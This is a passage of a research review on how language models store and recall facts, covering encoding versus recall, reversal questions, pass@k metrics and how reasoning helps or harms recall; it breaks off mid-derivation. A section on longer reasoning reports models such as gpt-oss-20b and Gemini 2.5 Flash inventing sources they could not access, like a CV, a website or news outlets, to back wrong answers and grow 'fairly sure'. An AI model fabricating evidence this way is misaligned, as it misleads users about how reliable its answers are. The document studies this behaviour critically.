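Language models do worse on obscure facts, and researchers have usually taken this to mean that the models never learned them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. The gap was substantially larger in recall than in encoding for 10 of the 13 models, all except the three smallest Gemma models.

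*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* argues that this widening gap is better evidence than the headline percentages, because an effect of the scoring rules would change both gaps together. That argument is weaker than it looks, because when nearly every fact passes a test, there is little room for a gap to appear. If we compare ratios of failure rates instead, rarity affects encoding more than recall in Gemini 3 Pro, which failed to encode rare facts eleven times as often as popular ones but failed to recall them only a little over twice as often.

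Out of 100 rare facts, Gemini 3 Pro would still fail to encode only about 5 or 6, and would encode but not directly recall about 35. Most of the room for reducing its errors on such facts is therefore in improving recall.

Even the "rare" facts here are in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. Results differ for facts with less coverage. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least-covered events, the models could neither produce the right answer nor reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. We would expect this if the facts were missing from the models, although the study did not use the original text to test whether they were encoded.

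### Questions asked in reverse

A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't give A when asked about B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The model may learn associations in only one direction, so that "Oasis" leads to "the Boardwalk" but not the other way round.

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer themselves. GPT-5, for example, scored 82.9% on direct questions about encoded facts and 74% on reverse ones. When the models could choose from four options, nine did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

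Their encoding test always runs from subject to object, which might favour direct questions. They found the same pattern when they included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

But multiple choice may not test the reverse association. If the options for the Boardwalk question include Oasis, a model can start from Oasis and check whether its first gig was at the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. A correct answer would show that the model has stored the fact, but not that it can recall the band when given only the club.

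Recognising an answer may also take less knowledge than producing it. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to judge whether a statement of a fact was true before they could state the fact themselves, and more training usually closed the gap. A model that can recognise a fact but not produce it may therefore have only partly learned it, in which case seeing the fact more often would help. That makes the distinction between "lost keys" (facts stored but not recalled) and "empty shelves" (facts never stored) less sharp, because more data could help with both.

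Elhelo and colleagues found something similar when they tracked facts through a model's training. Excluding true-or-false questions, which models mastered late, a fact that a model could already produce appeared on time in another format in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. For facts it could only pick out or judge, the range was 3% to 42%. This is a reason to give more weight to the completion test, in which the model has to produce the answer, than to multiple choice.

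### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare ones and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered only about 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For the strongest models, the second figure is based on very few facts, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40. GPT-5 mini is a better comparison because it failed to encode around 360. Reasoning recovered 19% of these, compared with 52% of the facts the model had encoded but could not recall directly.

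Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make answers more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model deduce the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall the fact itself.

To test the first explanation, they distinguish between being right occasionally and being right reliably. Suppose a model answers a question correctly k times out of n, so that its estimated chance of a correct answer is p̂ = k/n. The chance of at least m correct answers in a fresh set of n is

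P(K ≥ m) = Σ C(n, j) × p̂ʲ × (1 − p̂)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. A question counts at level m if this chance is above one half. If reasoning takes a model from no correct answers out of eight to two, the chance of getting at least one right in a new set is about 90%, but the chance of getting at least five right is only about 3%. Greater variety would therefore produce gains at low levels of m and not at high ones.

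With reasoning, the Gemini and GPT-5 models analysed became more likely to be right at least once and more likely to be right consistently. More varied answers alone can't explain both gains. The Gemma models did not improve in both ways. Prompting the three larger ones to reason made them more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right consistently. The benefit may depend on training a model to reason, although the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and training data.

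The case against deduction is less conclusive. A model could deduce a fact it had never stored, so if reasoning helped mainly through deduction, it should also help with facts that were not encoded. It does help a little. But a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They favour recall partly because the questions take only one step, so a model that stores the answer does not need to derive it. Recall is therefore the simpler explanation, but not the only possible one. Experiments on the reasoning text itself provide more direct evidence.

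The profiles also leave out any harm that reasoning does. A fact that a model knows without reasoning but gets wrong with reasoning still counts as direct recall. The total for facts known in either mode therefore slightly overstates how well a model does when it reasons.

### Why wording appeared not to matter

To test whether phrasing affects the results, the researchers compared two wordings of each question, one close to Wikipedia and one conversational. They did this for direct questions, reverse questions and the multiple-choice version of each, across 13 models with and without reasoning. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant differences in any of the 104 comparisons.

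This finding would contradict the view that rewording a question exposes ignorance only if individual answers stayed the same. The tests compared only overall success rates, which can hide changes in individual answers, as they did with the shuffled medical questions. If a model answers 1,500 of 2,000 questions correctly with each wording, it could still have lost 200 correct answers and gained 200 others. One question in five would then have changed its result, which only a count of the changed questions would show.

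The tests also used only two wordings in each direction, and the researchers had already discarded any fact with an ambiguous question. The result suggests that a clear conversational question works about as well, on average, as one that borrows Wikipedia's phrasing. It does not support the claim in *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* that the tests rule out wording as a cause of errors. The post itself recommends trying a reworded question first when a model fails.

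The direction of the question clearly mattered. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of failures involved only the reverse questions, such as "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?" as opposed to "Where did Oasis first play?" The person asking may see these as two ways of getting at the same fact.

### Later tests by other groups

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, though it uses a much smaller hint than a passage of Wikipedia. The researchers gave 16 open models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue, leaving out questions whose whole answer would be one token. In English, the hint corrected 40% to 50% of each model's errors, except in the three weakest models, where it corrected as little as a fifth. The share did not fall as models grew to 72 billion parameters. A random first token lowered accuracy.

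A correct hint also reveals part of the answer. A person told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris without knowing. The researchers therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that led to the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. The four models they tested continued the correct start more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the models had some trace of the right answer, but the effect is modest.

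Sok and colleagues also tested whether reasoning could correct the models' errors. When Llama 3.1 8B made 16 reasoned attempts at each question, at least one was right for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. Sok and colleagues treat a single right answer among the 16 as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues' criterion is much stricter, since it requires the model to complete a text correctly more than half the time without reasoning. The experiment supports the claim that many wrong answers are recoverable, but it doesn't confirm the 95% to 98% figure.

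The models also couldn't easily correct their errors on their own. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and picked the best result, the candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of questions, but the model usually picked its original wrong start.

Further training can worsen or improve a model's recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model on a specialised subject cut its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65.03% to 43.95%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts, so this comparison alone can't show that the lost answers were still stored. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can make stored facts easier to recall without adding new ones. This method works only if the model already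 produces the right answer occasionally.

### Declined answers

The results of Calderon and colleagues provide little evidence about whether models decline when they should, because the grade g leaves out declined answers and the instructions told models to respond only with the answer. A model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a perfect grade. If its one answer were wrong, it would get zero, the same as a model that gave eight wrong answers.

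This had little effect on the profiles, because the researchers excluded only 1% to 4% of facts for most models. But it means the 11% to 12% of facts the models still could not recall with reasoning are not a hallucination ratio. The profiles also can't show whether reasoning made the models more likely to guess at facts they had never encoded.

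## How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

Reasoning helps with arithmetic because each step produces a number that the next step needs. It is less obvious why reasoning would help with a question such as "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?", which takes only one step. Generating more text can't add the year to what the model has stored.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped the models they tested recall many facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Gekhman and colleagues propose that reasoning helps because generating more text gives the model more computation, and because the related facts it mentions make the right answer easier to recall.

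### The same model with reasoning on and off

The researchers tested three hybrid models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) on two sets of 1,000 closed-book questions, collecting up to 100 answers per question in each mode. SimpleQA-Verified contains realistic questions. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates, and the researchers took 250 questions from each of four: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and who someone is married to. These questions have many possible answers, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

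The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers and c of them are right, the standard estimate, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets out, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C again counts combinations, and the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. Suppose 3 of 100 answers are right. Then pass@1 is 3%, pass@10 is 27%, pass@50 is 88% and pass@100 is 100%. The score for a whole set is the average over its questions.

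Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, often by more at high k than at low k. Qwen3-32B gained the most, and its score on SimpleQA-Verified nearly doubled at some values of k. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

The Qwen result is harder to interpret because the researchers used its developer's recommended settings, which differ between the two modes. The model could select only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability with reasoning off, and 95% with reasoning on. A narrower choice makes unlikely answers rarer, which lowers pass@k at high k whether or not reasoning helps. The slightly higher temperature with reasoning off, which adds variety, would have offset this a little. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes.

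### Reach and reliability

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning unlocks answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. But pass@k at high k measures whether a model gives the right answer at least once in k tries, not how often it does. A model that answers a question correctly once in 100 tries gets full credit at k = 100, although someone who asks it once will almost certainly get a wrong answer.

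Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Model B always answers half the questions correctly and always fails the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 model A scores 99.9% and model B still scores 50%. They suggest reporting a different figure as well:

Cover@τ = share of questions on which the model's chance of a correct answer is at least τ

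At τ = 0.8, model A scores 0% and model B scores 50%. Someone who needs dependable answers would prefer model B, even though model A scores higher on pass@k at high k.

A model can also score well at a high k by guessing. Dragoi and colleagues tested an ordinary model on a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, and it solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Reasoning could likewise raise pass@100 on questions about years just by making the answers more varied.

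Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the gain also appears on EntityQuestions, where luck helps less, and when the model gives only one answer. Calderon and colleagues also found that models answer more consistently when they reason, which suggests that the gain is not all luck. The evidence therefore supports a real improvement in recall, but the improvement in single answers better reflects what a user would notice.

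Calling a fact "unreachable" is also too strong. A model that gives no right answer in 100 attempts could still have a 3% chance on each attempt, since it would then fail all 100 about 5% of the time. *Beyond Reasoning* tested this directly by using reinforcement learning to train three small models to answer without reasoning. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions. Among the test questions that the original models got wrong in all 128 attempts, the trained models answered 6% to 13% correctly on their first choice. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but 128 failures don't prove that a model lacks a fact.

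### Extra computation

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it starts its answer. Generating more tokens first allows more computation, because each position can use results from earlier positions. This might help the model even if the text itself is useless.

To test the idea, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Its single-answer accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%.

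The model might have done better just because it was in reasoning mode, which its training may have favoured. To test this, the researchers ran another version in the same mode with the phrase appearing only once. Repeating the phrase led to consistently higher pass@k than using it once, and the two versions differed only in length.

For example, the model answered 2019 to the question about Pennington when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't run, and gave the right year, 2018. It also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but answered incorrectly with the single phrase. The wrong answer was only a year off, so this example alone could easily be chance.

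In single answers, the meaningless text raised accuracy about three-quarters as much as ordinary reasoning did on SimpleQA-Verified, and nearly nine-tenths as much on EntityQuestions. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures for ordinary reasoning leave out 25 questions from one set and 39 from the other. Some of the gain may also come from the change of mode. On the pass@k curves, the meaningless text never matched real reasoning. Even so, the content of the reasoning seems to matter less for a user who asks once than those curves suggest.

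On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler text grew until the text reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The benefit here is the average relative gain in pass@k, weighted in proportion to k. Just over half the weight falls on values of k above 70, so the best length for a single answer could differ.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler text than when they answered directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training models to reason may also teach them to use the extra tokens for computation. That is plausible, but the newer and older models also differ in many other ways.

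### Related facts

When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons about a simple question, it tends to list possible answers, describe searches it would run and mention facts about the subject, but it rarely derives anything. The researchers compare the effect of mentioning related facts to priming in human memory, where thinking about one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

The researchers tested this by separating the facts from the rest of the reasoning. One language model extracted every self-contained factual statement, and another removed those that only repeated the question. The researchers then removed any statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They gave the remaining statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off and asked the question again.

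A list of facts also makes the input longer, so it might help only by allowing more computation. As a control, the researchers replaced the list with filler of about the same length that repeated the sentence "There is no factual information in the context." The table shows the results when they asked for the tenth King of Nepal.

| What the model had to work with | Its answer |
|---|---|
| The question, with reasoning off | Jitari Malla (wrong) |
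| The question, with reasoning on | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (right) |
| Facts about the earlier kings, with reasoning off | Birendra (right) |
| Filler of the same length, with reasoning off | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah (wrong, he was the seventh) |

With reasoning on, the model listed all ten kings in order. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth, but left the first nine. The model evidently had the answer in its parameters, and the list helped the model recall it. This is a clear example of a helpful list, but the question isn't a typical one-step question. It may take more than one step, because a model that knows the kings still has to count them. With the first nine already listed in order, the model only has to recall who came next.

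On both question sets, the facts raised pass@k well above the level with filler. They helped even more when the researchers switched reasoning on and replaced the model's reasoning with the facts. On EntityQuestions, this short list of facts then did as well as the full reasoning.

The filter could still leave a clue, since it kept statements that mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question. When the right name appears among a few candidates, recall becomes more like multiple choice. To check this, the researchers removed every statement that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than filler, so the answer's presence in the list may explain some of the effect but not all of it.

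In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around the same idea. They give a model a question and up to ten short factual statements that are not enough to answer it. The model learns to write additional statements, and a separate model with fixed parameters answers the question using the combined list. The first model is rewarded when that answer is right. Because only the added statements change, the researchers can attribute any improvement to them.

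With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method raised average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions from 24.4% to 31.3%. The gains were much smaller on sets of one-step questions that the training had not covered: 2.1 points on Natural Questions, 2.4 on TriviaQA and 0.8 on PopQA. An added statement could help by containing the correct answer, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to write down useful facts but provides less evidence that merely related facts make an answer easier to recall.

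### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model that recalls facts while reasoning can also produce false ones. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact extracted from the reasoning. They called a piece of reasoning clean if every fact was correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They excluded reasoning that contained no facts or any fact the checker could not confirm or refute. The table shows how often each kind led to a correct final answer.

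| Questions | Clean reasoning | Reasoning with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap must come from differences between the questions. A model that knows little about an obscure author will probably invent facts about them and get the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated reasoning about the same question, using only questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted each question's two success rates against each other and fitted a line, with a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passes close to zero, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time after clean reasoning would do so about 42% or 43% of the time after hallucinated reasoning.

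That is a much smaller gap. The slope is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the success rates come from as few as ten attempts and are quite noisy. Noise in the clean rates flattens the fitted line, which can produce a slope below 1 even if invented facts do no harm. Averaging the difference between each question's two rates would avoid this.

Even a firm gap would not prove that invented facts cause wrong answers. In one attempt, the model might start with the wrong person in mind, which would lead both to false statements and to a wrong answer. Longer reasoning also has more room for errors, and a model may reason for longer when it is struggling. To test for a cause, researchers could replace one true fact with a false one, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes. The experiments with filler changed the reasoning directly in this way, but the comparison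 of clean and hallucinated reasoning did not. (Work on longer reasoning looks more closely at how one error can lead to others.)

The fact-checker adds some uncertainty too. It was instructed to label a fact incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it may have counted some obscure but true facts as invented. The researchers agreed with all 20 labels they checked by hand, but that is a small sample.

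Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if they kept only the attempts with better reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, choosing at random among all attempts gave 27.9% accuracy. Keeping only attempts that mentioned facts raised this to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. This filtering has limited use for answering questions, since a system that can search the web to check the facts could usually look up the answer instead. They suggest using the checks during training, to reward models for reasoning with accurate facts.

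Reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without reasoning for each TriviaQA question, using Qwen3 models of five sizes. The figures are shares of all questions.

| Model | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it | Net gain |
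|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 3.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 4.0 points |

With reasoning, the 8B model lost about two right answers for every three it gained. When it lost one, the reasoning text often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". But if the answers were randomly sampled, some would have changed between two runs of the same mode. The table doesn't include such a comparison, so it may overstate how many right answers the model loses because of reasoning. The net gain is less affected because chance gains and losses tend to cancel out.

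### Training models to recall

Developers have mostly trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether such models also reason well when recalling facts. Reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because gpt-oss-20b normally reasons before it answers, and the researchers had to force it to leave its reasoning empty for the lower score.

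Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score again, to 61.2%. Across four models and two sets of factual questions, the phrase raised scores by an average of 0.8 points. On a mathematics test, it slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models. Ma and Hewitt take this as a sign that the models had not learned to do their best reasoning on factual questions.

They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and the right format but not for the quality of its reasoning. Its score on unseen TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also improved by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, but on the much harder SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant.

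Training did not noticeably improve the reasoning. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and when the trained model corrected an earlier error, it often simply reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling". On a question about a dam, the trained model suggested Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly answering Mexico.

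Training may therefore have improved the model's recall more than its reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* supports this explanation, since its models improved by about 27% in relative terms without reasoning at all. Asking the original models to reason step by step helped less, and less consistently. Taking the most common of 32 answers barely helped, because a right answer that appears only occasionally won't be chosen.

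Prompts can sometimes achieve part of the same effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts. They scored the most common of three answers instead of using pass@k, to measure reliable access to knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 by 23.7 points when both answered directly. When both were prompted to work through the coding system before answering, the gap fell to 7.5 points.

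A model can identify code 57.95, for example, by recalling the chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and finally the entry for replacing a urinary catheter. The ordinary model evidently had much of this knowledge already. But a code's place in the system also narrows the options, so some of the gain may come from deduction, which helps much less with questions such as who wrote a particular book. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the paired models differ in other parts of their training, so learning to reason may not account for all of the original gap.

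### Facts and reasoning in science problems

Science problems need both facts and reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why a model fails. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, separated them with a method much like the one used for the King of Nepal. They extracted general facts from one model's reasoning and gave them to another model along with the problem. (They are a different team from the one that wrote the survey of knowledge boundaries.)

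The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| What the model had to work with | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| Facts from its own reasoning | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| Facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| The question alone, after the most successful reasoning training | 41.6% | 39.4% |

Facts from DeepSeek-R1 helped more than any of the reasoning training. A model's own facts made little difference, probably because the model would have produced them anyway. These results don't show whether the smaller models lacked the facts from DeepSeek-R1 or had stored them but didn't recall them.

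The researchers trained the two small models on mathematical reasoning, with no science material. They turned the facts in the trained models' reasoning into quiz questions. On the facts from GPQA problems, Qwen scored 72.3% before training and 73.0% after, while Llama scored 70.9% before and 68.9% after. Training had apparently added little scientific knowledge.

Yet the trained models mentioned more useful facts. On MMLU-Pro, another set of multiple-choice questions, the original Qwen model scored 59.0% when given facts from its own reasoning and 63.7% when given facts from the mathematics-trained version. Li and colleagues conclude that learning to reason helps a model bring up relevant knowledge it already has. But the quiz scores are averages, so the original model might still not have known the most useful facts. Choosing which facts to mention is also part of solving a science problem,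 so a well-chosen list may show the model how to approach the problem as well as supply knowledge.

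## The view that longer reasoning produces more wrong answers

Some reasoning may help a model recall facts, but Zhao, Hooi and Ng (not the team that studied rewording) found that extra reasoning rarely made models more accurate and that several models gave more wrong answers. Their study was first published in 2025 and has since been revised.

### Fourteen models at different levels of effort

The researchers tested 14 reasoning models without search on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions reflect what people look up, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". The FRAMES questions usually take several steps to answer, such as "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" The prompt told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined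 more than 80% of questions with this instruction, so the researchers left it out for those two.

Accuracy barely changed for most models. On all three sets, o4-mini generated over eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, with almost no effect on accuracy. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning off.

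The hallucination ratio, the share of all questions answered wrongly, moved much more. The table shows the clearest changes on SimpleQA.

| Model | Change in hallucination ratio with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 |
| o3-mini | up 12 |
| GPT-5 | up 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 |

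Most of the other seven models showed no steady trend. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that longer reasoning seldom reduces wrong answers to factual questions and in some models adds many of them.

The prompt could matter more than the amount of reasoning. At its normal reasoning length, Qwen3-8B got 30% of the SimpleQA questions wrong when told to answer only if sure, and more than 90% wrong without that instruction.

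### From declining to guessing

If the share of wrong answers rises by 25 points and accuracy hardly changes, the share of questions the model declines must fall by about 25 points. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by tracking individual questions from low to high effort. On SimpleQA, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two sets, the figure was over 85%.

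The 95% figure shows where the new errors came from, but it doesn't show whether longer reasoning tends to spoil right answers. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, gpt-oss-20b answered only about 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so there were very few right answers to spoil. Even if right answers and declined questions were equally likely to become wrong answers with longer reasoning, nearly all the new errors would come from declined questions.

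Improvements also came mostly from declining to answer. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA at high effort, it declined 93.1% of the time and answered correctly 6.9%. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined in 88.8% of such cases. Longer reasoning made some models more willing to answer and others less willing, without adding much to either group's knowledge. The researchers leave the cause open, but one possibility is the way developers reward models during training.

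The extra computation had a more consistent effect when it was used to answer each question repeatedly. The researchers had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. Accuracy rose by a few points at most, but wrong answers fell for every model, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the reduction again came from models declining to answer. This is probably because wrong guesses tend to differ, while "I don't know" is the same every time and can become the most common response.

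### How a guess gathers support

One SimpleQA question is about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association for AI researchers. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then declined to answer. At high effort, it began with 2008 and 2004 before suggesting "maybe in 2005". To support this, it wrote that it recalled reading the announcement, that his CV might list the award, and finally that his name was on the 2005 list on AAAI's website. By the end it wrote that it was "fairly sure", and it answered 2005.

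The model couldn't open a CV or a website, so none of these details was evidence. It also wrote that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the right answer. Several times it repeated the instruction to answer only if sure, and each time it then generated more support for 2005.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked about the bond set for Jeffrey Epstein in July 2006, which was $3,000. With 256 tokens, it ran out and declined to answer. With 512, it cited CNN and *The New York Times* in its reasoning as agreeing on $2 million, although it had no access to either.

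These are individual cases, so the researchers also measured where gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appeared in its reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier with longer reasoning, but these are proportions of texts with very different lengths. If the reasoning were eight times longer at high effort, the wrong answer would first appear after about three times as many tokens as at low effort. The model may therefore take longer to reach its wrong answer. It then has much more text left in which to repeat it, and the repetitions did become more frequent.

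Researchers had described a related problem before reasoning models existed. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model yes-or-no questions that take several steps, such as whether a number is prime, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before showing any working. When that answer was wrong, the explanation that followed supported it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

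The researchers then put each false claim to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong, GPT-4 87% and the Llama model 94%. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. The models could therefore have avoided many of these false claims, which they seem to have made to stay consistent with an answer they had already given.

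Snowballing helps explain the Mylopoulos example, but it doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. Asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to think step by step greatly reduced their errors, because they no longer committed to an answer at the start. Both then got every question about US senators right, though they still got about 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight connection questions wrong. Errors still occurred when an early step was wrong. In one case, GPT-3.5 invented a third flight out of a city that had two, then used that flight in its route. When the researchers combined three questions into one, both models got more than half of the combined questions wrong, even with step-by-step reasoning.

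Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in longer reasoning. They wrote 1,515 questions about the technical documents that define how the internet works, so they could check each claim against the source. The table compares questions a reasoning model got right with questions it got wrong even though the facts were probably in its training data.

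| Average per piece of reasoning | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1,029 | 1,409 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.73 |
| Times the model reconsidered a claim | 4.40 | 9.33 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.92 | 37.14 |
| Phrases such as "but wait" | 12.73 | 27.85 |

Lu and colleagues argue that reconsidering a claim often reinforces it without any new support. Wrong reasoning contained more hedging words partly because it was longer, but it still had about 1.6 times as many per token as correct reasoning. The extra reasoning may also result from the question being hard rather than cause the error. Reconsidering did often help, since even in the cases it got wrong, the model corrected or rejected just over half of the false claims it had generated itself.

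The team also edited faulty reasoning and let the model continue. The model accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the cases ended without the hallucination. Edits near the start had more influence than later ones. Correcting an early mistake should have worked more often if that mistake were responsible for everything after it. In many cases, the model rejected the correction and introduced new false claims. We would expect this if the model lacked the fact, or couldn't recall it, and would have gone wrong from almost any starting point.

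### What a fixed model cannot add

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning can overturn a correct direct answer. They point out that longer reasoning creates no new evidence about a fact the model is unsure of. Zhao and colleagues make this idea precise for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays.

Suppose a question c has m possible answers, all equally likely, and let A be the correct one. The mutual information I(A; p̂ | c) measures how much information the whole trained model, p̂, contains about A. It is zero if training left no information about the answer in the model, and ln m if the model's parameters completely determine the answer.

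The model generates reasoning T and then a final answer R̂. At every step, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the model and the text so far. Suppose that Mylopoulos had become a Fellow in a different year but training had somehow produced exactly the same model. Its reasoning would have followed the same probabilities. The truth can therefore affect the answer only through what training left in the model:

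A → p̂ → T → R̂

A step in such a chain can lose information about A but can't add any. This rule is the data-processing inequality, and it gives

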